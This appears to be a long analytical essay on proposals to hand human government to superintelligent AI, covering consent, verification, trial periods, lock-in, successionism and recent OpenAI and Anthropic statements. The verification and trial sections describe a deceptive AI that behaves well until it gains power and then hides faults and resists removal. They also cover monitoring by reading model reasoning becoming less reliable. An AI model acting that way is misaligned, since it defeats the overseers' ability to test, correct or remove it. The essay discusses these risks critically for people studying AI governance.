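A more everyday argument starts from self-driving cars. Once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers, people should drive less, and supporters of handover would extend this reasoning to other decisions. The comparison works for many tasks but poorly for government. Voters want different things, whereas nearly everyone in a car wants to arrive alive. Engineers can count crashes over millions of similar journeys, but nobody can compare rulers by running the same country repeatedly under each one. A ruler may also be harder to remove than a faulty car is to recall.

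Teslo quotes a gloomier case for handover from an employee of a large AI company. The employee said that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everybody dying. If his forecast that nobody can stop superintelligence is wrong, he loses most of his reason for accepting handover.

### Ball, Teslo and Zhou

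Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, gave the belief another name in his essay *The Silent Consensus*. He told Axios that the belief was extremely common in AI safety circles and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." If Ball is right, many people who build AI expect a change in who governs but have never put it to the public. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has rejected Ball's description and said he does not hold the view.

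In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the post that launched his team's blog, Ball (2026) asked how a free society should change to preserve individual rights and agency. He began with James Madison's 1788 question of whether "parchment barriers" were enough to restrain people with power. Madison had seen American state legislatures ignore the written limits on their authority, so he proposed giving each branch of government the means and a motive to resist the others. A written constitution for a ruling AI would have the same weakness, and Madison's remedy might not help, because a human court or parliament may be unable to resist a superintelligence. The blog's posts express their writers' opinions, not OpenAI's.

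Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, published her essay after living in San Francisco for three weeks. She was struck by how little even the happy scenarios offered. People would live in comfort but no longer decide where their civilisation was going, and she found no satisfying account of how they would stay useful to one another. She considers this closer to a dystopia than a utopia.

She also told the *New York Times* that basically all earlier technology aimed to give people more agency, whereas the stated goal of AI is now to reduce it. A bicycle takes its rider where she chooses, and a printing press lets its owner reach readers he could never have met. But earlier machines also took agency from some people while giving it to others. Factory owners gained control over production, while weavers who had set their own hours had to work the factory's. Present AI also helps many people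 do things they couldn't do before. Teslo's contrast is therefore convincing about the aim of handover, but much less so about AI in general.

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) goes further and denies that any AI could be fit to rule. He thinks every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills. This counts against *coherent extrapolated volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Zhou says nobody has a single will of this kind to hand over. He also expects any permanent peace to have permanent losers, who would be right to resist it.

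A puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785 supports part of this. Suppose a town has one empty site, and three equal groups of residents rank its possible uses:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Park | Clinic | Housing |
| Pensioners | Clinic | Housing | Park |
| Tenants | Housing | Park | Clinic |

A town might have to choose between a park, a clinic and housing, where two-thirds of residents prefer the park to the clinic, two-thirds prefer the clinic to housing, and two-thirds prefer housing to the park. A superintelligence could know every resident's wishes perfectly and still not find out what the town wants, because whichever option it picked, a majority would prefer another. It would have to choose a decision rule, and the winner would depend on that rule.

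But human councils face the same problem and still build clinics. Zhou shows that perfect alignment with everyone is impossible, but Alexander could reply that an AI only has to do better than present governments. Zhou's objection is much stronger against a ruler nobody can remove, because in a democracy the tenants who lose a vote this year can find allies and win the next one.

Farrell and Shalizi, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, raise a different doubt. They don't think AGI promises a truly post-human bureaucracy.

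Zhou also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can now often identify him as the author when he gives it his unpublished essays, or as few as ten of his own messages to Claude. This could make opposition harder, because political critics have long relied on anonymity. Madison, for example, published as "Publius". Critics of a ruling AI that could recognise their prose would be safe only if it were very tolerant.

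### Who would have to agree?

Zhou states for the record that he does not consent to a handover, and Teslo asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play. A defender of handover could answer that existing governments don't have everyone's consent either. David Hume made this point in 1748, when he compared people born under a government to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

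Voters can replace their leaders, and their children can do the same. A referendum to hand control permanently to AI would take that power from everyone born later, even if 90 per cent of today's voters agreed. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it. His objection to a choice that cancels all later ones also applies to a permanent handover, even though a comfortable life under a kind AI would not be slavery.

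The objection that some people did not consent is weaker when people can end the arrangement. If a country voted to let an AI run its courts for five years, the citizens who voted against it would be in the same position as people who lose any election. Consent would still be a problem across borders, because a superintelligence with authority over one country's army would affect its neighbours, who had no vote.

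### Could anyone check that it was good?

Alexander's godlike AI takes power only after people have satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. Teslo doubts that they could ever determine this, and ordinary statistics show part of the difficulty. Suppose testers examine 3,000 of an AI's decisions and find nothing wrong. They can then be about 95 per cent confident that it goes wrong in fewer than one in 1,000 cases of the same kind, since

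(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

An AI that made a million decisions a year could pass this test and still make nearly 1,000 bad ones annually.

More tests would lower that number, but they would all take place while people could still switch the AI off. An AI that intended to behave well only until it had power would pass them all. Looking inside the system might reveal such a plan, but Pachocki says that OpenAI mainly does something like this by reading a model's written reasoning, and that this method is becoming less reliable. People could ask a second AI to check the first, but they would then need a reason to trust the second.

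It also matters who judges whether a system can be trusted, because a company that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it would have a strong interest in concluding that it can. Even a system that was good when it took power might later redesign itself or meet situations its makers never thought about.

Verification may still be possible, because researchers might learn to read an AI's goals from its internal activity. People also trust surgeons and pilots without certainty. But an incompetent surgeon can lose her licence, and people might not be able to take back control from an AI that directs society.

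### Taking power back

A trial period looks like the obvious compromise. Its value depends on whether people would notice a bad ruler and manage to remove it. Suppose human government is worth 60 points a year, a good AI ruler is worth 100, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the AI is good. The long-run value of a trial is then

V = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (60r + (1 − r)B),

where r is the chance that people detect and remove a bad AI, and B is the yearly value of living under one that stays.

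If a bad AI is merely useless (B = 0), V is 90 + 6r, and handover beats human government even if nobody could ever reverse it. If a bad AI is a catastrophe (B = −1,000), V is −10 + 106r, and the trial beats human government only if r is above about 66 per cent. The numbers are made up, but they show why people who agree about the chance of a good AI can still disagree about handover. Trials are also awkward because the power to end one is valuable only when the AI is bad, and a bad AI has the most reason to hide its faults and resist removal.

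The Roman republic ran this kind of trial with people. In an emergency it appointed a dictator with sweeping powers, usually for six months at most. The early dictators gave up the office, but Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The Senate had no army that could make him leave, so a group of senators killed him, and the republic did not recover. Opponents of a superintelligence might not even be able to destroy it.

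People might also lose control without noticing. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux asks how people would know that they were losing their agency as they passed more decisions to machines. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. A parliament in that position could keep the legal right to dismiss its AI but not know when to do so.

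### If the AI really would rule better

Suppose an AI passed every test and really would govern better than people. Mill considered nearly the same case in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he imagined a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" in charge of a passive people. He thought such a government would be bad even if every decision were right, because people who have no part in their common affairs stop thinking about them and lose the ability to manage them.

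An AI that agreed with Mill could leave some affairs to people, such as running a town's schools, to keep them in practice. But if the AI stepped in whenever the town was about to make a serious mistake, local politics would be close to one of Danaher's games, which take real skill but have trivial stakes. If it let serious mistakes happen, it would give up some of the good results that people had handed over control to get.

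Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares rule by AI with autocracy, which might also make decisions more efficiently, and says people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security. Many people seem to feel this way about human rulers. Norway's civil service could probably run many countries better than their own governments do, but hardly anyone in those countries campaigns for Norwegian rule.

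It may be too strong to say that people should never hand over government to an AI. If human government carries a 0.1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, the chance over a century is about 9.5 per cent. Most of the victims, including children, would have had no influence over the decision, and those killed would lose self-rule too. Self-rule is worth a good deal of inefficiency, but it is hard to believe it is worth any amount of danger. The case against handover is therefore more secure when it also relies on the difficulty of verifying and removing an AI ruler.

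### What Axios reported and what Amodei denied

Amodei wrote those words in response to *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an Axios story by Mills (2026) published on 25 November 2026, the week after Anthropic went public. Citing sources, Mills reported that a common view inside the company was that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson said in the story that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

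The headline's phrase, "surrendering human free will", means much more than surrendering some decisions. Anyone who lets an AI write software has already let it make some decisions.

Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first, and that AI systems might lead scientific research and give orders to human researchers. Each of these remarks concerns a particular field, although a shot fired by an autonomous weapon can't be taken back. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* came closer to describing a general handover. It suggested, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people, with their judgement perhaps derived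 from human values. A system that decided everyone's income would have a large share in governing, whatever its official role.

An Anthropic slide revealed in a lawsuit described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, traces the slide to a 2023 presentation about Anthropic's safety policy and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

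Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports him saying that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from start to finish. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), he called AI government "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about AI that drives cars, designs cancer drugs or writes software. He would accept limits on some uses, to protect jobs or to keep AI from building its successors with too little supervision. The second limit would affect Anthropic, which has said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September.

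Several people were not satisfied with Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its story. In its follow-up, reprinted as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), people familiar with discussions at the company still said it was common there to believe that AI would take over decisions that people now make. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. But Mowshowitz, who often criticizes AI companies, found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public.

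Most of these accounts are compatible, because Amodei denied holding the view himself, while Axios's sources were mainly describing employees. The number of employees who hold it is unknown. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside AI companies, but this is one newcomer's estimate, not a poll.

The dispute was also commercial. Mowshowitz reads the "top AI executives" in the Axios story as largely a reference to OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. Earlier that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei later used, and Alexandr Wang of Meta had also spoken against handing society over. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him about the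 slogans. No head of a leading AI company was publicly defending handover. Elon Musk came closest, predicting that people would become "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, though he has also backed brain implants to help them keep up.

### Is there another plan?

Mowshowitz thinks the executives' denials miss the difficulty. He also opposes handover, but every alternative he has seen either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. In his view, most AI companies know that people don't want handover, have no better plan, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody, perhaps the AI, will work something out.

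He examines a proposal by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI. Barak wants people to keep control by monitoring AI closely and by keeping misaligned systems less capable than well-aligned ones and never capable enough to endanger the world. Barak admits that on the present course people would quickly lose control. His plan would need a cap on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

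Parekh would prefer billions of AI systems working for eight billion people to one or two in charge. That way, no single mistake would affect everybody. But people who gave their AI more freedom to act might keep outcompeting those who checked every decision, which would give each owner a reason to stop checking. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" describes something like this in organisations, which he says come to hand over more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original aims.

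Mowshowitz's claim rests on two disputable assumptions. The first is that a superintelligence would be so much more capable than people that they would control it in name only. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this, so they think ordinary oversight is already a plan. The second is that a decision not to build superintelligence would be more stable than the alternatives. Governments would have to stop every company and rival state from building it for as long as the danger lasted, even though each would gain by cheating. Such an agreement might hold, since governments could watch the large data centres that training requires, but it would face the same competitive pressure that he thinks would ruin the other plans.

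### Successionism

People can support handover because they want humanity to survive in comfort. *Successionism*, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, is a separate position. Teslo doesn't think it is common, but she has overheard people say that all humans could disappear if something better took their place.

She considers Ginevra Lily Davis's essay *The Silicon Man* the best account of the impulse. Davis suggests that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose and writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon". She calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and then has nothing left to do. Teslo says Musk became interested in AI partly to oppose the successionism of Google's co-founder Larry Page. But Musk has since said that superintelligence reaching the stars would be "a great success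 condition for a biological bootloader".

Calling humanity a bootloader presupposes that people exist to create greater minds, which is the point in dispute. An engineer writes a bootloader to load a system, but evolution has no such plan. Even if people do create greater minds, it doesn't follow that this was their purpose or that they should leave afterwards, just as parents who raise a child more gifted than themselves don't owe her their lives.

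Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, makes a more careful case. He uses the term *worthy successor* for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should prefer it to determine the future of life. Among other things, it would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and forms of value. Requiring consciousness addresses the objection that machines might fill the galaxy with activity that nobody experiences. But philosophers don't agree on how to tell whether a machine is conscious, so no one knows how to check that a successor meets this requirement. A mistake would replace eight billion people, who certainly have experiences, with machines that may have none.

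The philosopher Émile Torres is among successionism's most persistent critics. In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes *terminal extinction*, in which our species disappears for good, from *final extinction*, in which it also leaves no successors. People who say they want to prevent human extinction may mean only the final kind, and would count a future of thriving machines and no humans as a success. Torres objects that every person alive could die in such a future. The distinction is also useful outside debates about successionism, since a company's promise to protect "humanity" offers people much less protection if the company counts its own software as part of humanity.

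A gentler version of the view involves no deaths. It compares humanity to the aristocracy, which lost power as industry grew. Many aristocrats still lived well, other people's interests counted too, and few of us think the aristocracy should have been able to veto the change. Britain's hereditary peers, for instance, lost their veto over most laws in 1911, and hardly anyone now thinks this wronged them.

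This is a fair challenge to the argument from consent, since a group can't always claim a right to keep its power. But the peers had power over other people, while much of what humanity would lose is power over itself. The peers also kept the protection of courts run by people much like them. Their loss was justified by what millions of other people gained, so the comparison depends on AI systems having interests of their own.

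## Which choices could fix the long-run future

A permanent handover would bind people who have not been born yet, and so would a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Both are examples of *lock-in*, in which a state of affairs, such as a set of values or rulers, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. History gives some reason to doubt that anyone could bring this about. Empires, religions and constitutions have all changed or disappeared, and a common view is that the effects of today's choices will eventually "wash out" too.

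The philosopher William MacAskill answers this objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) by noting that a roulette ball moves wildly while the wheel spins but still settles in one slot. Past rulers lost control of the future because they died, could not choose their successors' values and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. New inventions and foreign rivals also upset their plans. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove most of these obstacles within years or decades. He expects this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This figure is his own view, and he gives no calculation for it.

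His argument builds on *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say a feature of society becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. The feature can keep changing afterwards. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world with superintelligence, the winner's government might change a great deal over the centuries, but the future could still depend on which country had won.

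### An AI that guards a constitution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would let people preserve detailed goals perfectly and build institutions that would probably pursue them for millions of years. MacAskill describes how a world government could do this by training an AGI to enforce a constitution, making all military and police robots obey the AGI, and storing copies of it in several places. The working AGIs would change as they learned, so the government would sometimes restart an original copy to check that they still had the same goals.

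Copies give good protection against accidents. Suppose a government keeps five copies, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being damaged in a given year. Every year, a computer repairs the damaged copies to match the majority. This method fails only if at least three copies are damaged in the same year, which should happen about once in 100,000 years. With eleven copies, the method should fail about once in two billion years.

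This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but an enemy could attack them all at once, and a mistake in the original would be in every copy. Pachocki doesn't think developers can yet reliably give AI the goals they intend, so a government that tried to lock in a bill of rights might lock in a misreading of it. The case that goals could be preserved is therefore much stronger than the case that they would be chosen correctly.

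### Rulers who never leave

A ruler could also stay alive indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Later rulers might need no secret police, because they could design their citizens to approve of them. Even without a dictator, people who could choose their children's values might entrench the moral opinions of their own time, including the mistaken ones.

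Nobody needs all these powers at the start. A government that is secure for 10 years could use them to become secure for another 20, and then for another 40. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Whether it works depends on how quickly the danger falls. Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in its first 10 years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the risk halves with each period, the chance that the regime lasts for ever is

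0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81.

If the risk stays at 10 per cent a period, the regime has less than an even chance of lasting 1,270 years, and it will eventually collapse. MacAskill gives good reasons to expect the risk to fall, but nobody has shown that it would keep falling. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

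### Early claims on space

Power might become permanent even without a world government. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first can keep it. If the first to settle a system were allowed to own it, the groups that were most powerful at the time of settlement would hold nearly everything from then on. Auctioning star systems instead would favour whoever was richest at the time of the auction.

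MacAskill thinks we could send small probes to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, because doing so would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's output. But one minute of the Sun's output equals roughly 40 million years of human energy use at the present rate, so the timing depends on a huge industrial expansion happening first.

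A race for resources could begin in our own solar system. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that one country or company could use a brief technological lead to take unowned resources there, then outgrow its rivals without fighting them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but lawyers disagree about who owns what a company mines there.

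The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defenders would have the advantage in a war in space. No one has fought a war between stars, and if attackers had the advantage, later settlers could take everything from the first ones. The first settlers' claims would then do very little to fix the long-run future.

### What competition selects for

Competition could also undo a settlement without a war. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a scenario in which uploaded human minds hire outside modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decision-making. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out to rivals that don't. The result could be a rich, technologically advanced society with nobody conscious in it. In the paper's other scenario, the workers are still conscious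 but do nothing except drudgery, because love, jokes and games no longer help anyone compete.

People who kept spending on pleasures could end up with a much smaller share of wealth even while they grew richer. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One spends a little on music and holidays, and its wealth grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other's grows by 3 per cent. After 500 years the first group is about 20,000 times as rich as it was, but it owns less than 1 per cent of the two groups' combined wealth. Bostrom would still count this as a disaster, because the second group would have used up resources that could have supported better lives.

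In a 1998 paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to space. The colonists at the frontier would descend from whoever had spread fastest, so over time the people there would value speed above nearly everything else, whatever the first colonists had valued.

Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?* distinguishes two problems. The first is a wasteful race that everybody would prefer to slow down, so an enforceable treaty would help them all. The second is competition with what he calls "locusts", agents that want growth for its own sake, and a treaty doesn't help against them. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Someone who wanted to live in that galaxy couldn't do the same without destroying what they wanted, and would have nothing to offer the locusts in return for stopping.

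Carlsmith also thinks that people will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers, but that their values could still compete if capable AI systems acted on them, just as parents can hire a guard stronger than themselves to protect their children. He adds that even locusts would need intelligence and spaceships, so their world might contain some consciousness and variety.

Beren Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) explores how human values might survive competition among many AIs. A reader of the LessWrong version thought parts of the talk suggested that competition might select for friendship, play and democracy. The reader disagreed, partly because an AI with more chips can just make more copies of itself, which gives it less need of friends. Bostrom considered a different hope, that competition would preserve art and humour as ways of showing off, like a peacock's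 tail. He doubted it, because an auditor could check somebody's abilities more efficiently than a poem could display them.

Bostrom's remedy is to change what succeeds, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy their lives. A country that did this alone would fall behind the others, so he thinks the remedy would require a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a self-enforcing shared moral code, and it might interfere very little with daily life.

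Competition is therefore a good objection to any settlement that lets serious rivals grow, but a much weaker one to a singleton or to star systems that nobody can invade. It also gives well-meaning people a reason to want lock-in. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, which frightens him because the same powers could produce tyranny or a world where nobody learns anything new. MacAskill adds that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than most to be cruel.

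### What can wait for a superintelligence

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if people will soon have an aligned superintelligence, they can reasonably leave some hard problems to it, but not others. A cure for ageing can wait, and so can deciding how best to use a distant galaxy, as long as nobody has claimed it.

A problem can't be left for future AI to solve if it arrives before that AI does. For example, an AI that can design a biological weapon might come earlier than one that people trust to defend against such weapons. Other problems can't wait because the chance to solve them will pass. Institutions take years to reform, and an early decision about the rights of digital minds could become a precedent that later courts follow.

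Agreements to share power are the clearest case. If two countries each think they have an even chance of winning the race to superintelligence, both might prefer a guaranteed half of the benefits to a coin toss for all of them, so they could agree to share. Once one country has won, it has much less reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare agreeing in advance to deciding behind a veil of ignorance, before anyone knows which side of the bargain they will be on.

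Whoever controls the superintelligence decides what to ask it, so even a perfectly aligned one would help a dictator stay in power. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want democracies to spread data centres and chip production among themselves, and want many people and countries to have access to the best AI. They also want people to start designing rules for digital minds and property in space now. Starting early is risky because the people writing those rules will know less than anyone who comes later. Rules that expired after ten years would reduce that risk.

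### Survival and quality

Some people who worry about the long-run future work mainly on preventing extinction. MacAskill, in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Moorhouse, asks whether they should do more to improve the futures in which people survive. The underlying model is a multiplication:

expected value = chance of survival × quality of the future if people survive.

Quality here means the share of the best possible value that a surviving civilisation would achieve. Suppose survival is 80 per cent likely and quality is 10 per cent.

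| | Survival | Quality | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Certain survival | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Better quality | 80% | 30% | 24% |

Making survival certain adds 2 points, while raising quality to 30 per cent adds 16. For small changes, one extra point of quality adds as much as eight extra points of survival.

The answer depends almost entirely on the assumption that a surviving civilisation would reach 10 per cent of the best possible value. If it would reach 90 per cent instead, guaranteeing survival would add 18 points, while making the surviving civilisation as good as possible would add only 8. MacAskill and Moorhouse take low figures seriously because they think futures directed by humans could vary dramatically in value. Someone who thinks a free, healthy and prosperous world is already close to the best possible will choose a high figure,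 and no measurement could settle the disagreement.

The table also doesn't account for how much effort each improvement would take. People know some ways to make a pandemic less likely, but nobody knows how to triple the quality of the next million years. Some futures might also be worse than no future at all. If quality were negative, survival would count as a loss in the formula.

A more personal objection is that, in the model, survival matters only for the future it makes possible. In the example, the deaths of everyone now alive would mean losing a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and a dull but painless future could mean losing far more. Many people think killing eight billion people is a different kind of wrong from failing to create a wonderful civilisation, and would refuse to measure both on one scale.

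MacAskill would give extinction even less weight. If humans died out but most other mammals didn't, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent. On those guesses, the chance that our part of the universe would stay empty is only about one in four. He applies the same reasoning to an AI takeover, since AI would probably build a civilisation too. People who say that nobody can predict the quality of the far future therefore can't consistently say that preventing an AI takeover would improve it.

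### A limit with no number

Several recent proposals would slow AI development or keep choices open. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman as named authors, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

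Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's first proposed threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But she points out that OpenAI did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if a company didn't.

OpenAI does suggest a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

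(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N).

For two words with probabilities of ½ and ⅛, this is √16 = 4, the same score as a model that had to guess among four equally likely words each time. A lower score is better.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is useful for comparing models on the same text, but it is an odd basis for limiting AI capability relative to human ability. Language models already predict text much better than people do, so perplexity doesn't measure how far a model exceeds human ability at anything else. A developer could also make a system more capable without changing its perplexity by giving it better tools or more time to reason.

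Brock's deeper objection, in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), is that nobody has justified assuming that intelligence comes in amounts. He quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 admission that intelligence is "what the tests test". A limit could still work without a theory of intelligence. For example, motor-racing authorities have limited engine size for decades to keep speeds down, and this has helped, although teams keep finding other ways to go faster.

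Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is nearly right about the proposal as it stands, because no company could break a limit that has no number. But even a limit with no permanent maximum would be a real constraint if it moved only when an independent body had seen enough evidence.

### Six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay, which he called very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

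The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's essay a "step in the right direction, but not far enough". A delay at one company also leaves its rivals free to keep training.

The six-week delay could still matter even if it hardly changed the date of superintelligence. Anthropic could never get back a dangerous model once thieves had copied it, so six weeks of better security might prevent something irreversible. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) also noted that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

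Amodei wants laws to go further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles Amodei proposes, which include outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But he considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so will probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. If China refused, he would have America resume as slowly as it could. His plan would provide much more time than Anthropic's, but only if a government adopts it and China responds.

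### Viatopia

These measures don't settle what people should do with the extra time. MacAskill offers a partial answer in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* He proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a halfway stage from which society would have a good chance of reaching something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is.

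MacAskill contrasts aiming for viatopia with designing a perfect society, which people have repeatedly got wrong, and with solving only the most urgent problem at any given time. A government following the second approach would have no way to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer. Viatopia would have things that are useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible and help better arguments win over time. One version is the *long reflection*, an idea he promoted with the philosopher Toby Ord, in which a safe and stable society debates what a good future would be before committing to one.

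Formally, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which MacAskill defines as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Nobody can calculate that for a real society, so people would have to judge by the list of useful conditions, which he calls provisional.

One condition for viatopia is that nobody can easily overturn it. Without that condition, the first group to gain a large enough lead could end the debate and impose its own answer. But an authority strong enough to stop every such group could also end the debate, so viatopia would need some of the same checks on power as any other government. One reader suggested that society should never settle on a final answer, in case what looked like a grand vision turned out to be narrow.

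Another reader doubted that any "we" could choose a direction together, since most people are unwilling or unable to discuss it and the rest can't agree. OpenAI and Anthropic both called for shared rules on the same day in November, which is mild evidence against this view, but neither had yet agreed to a limit that the other could enforce.
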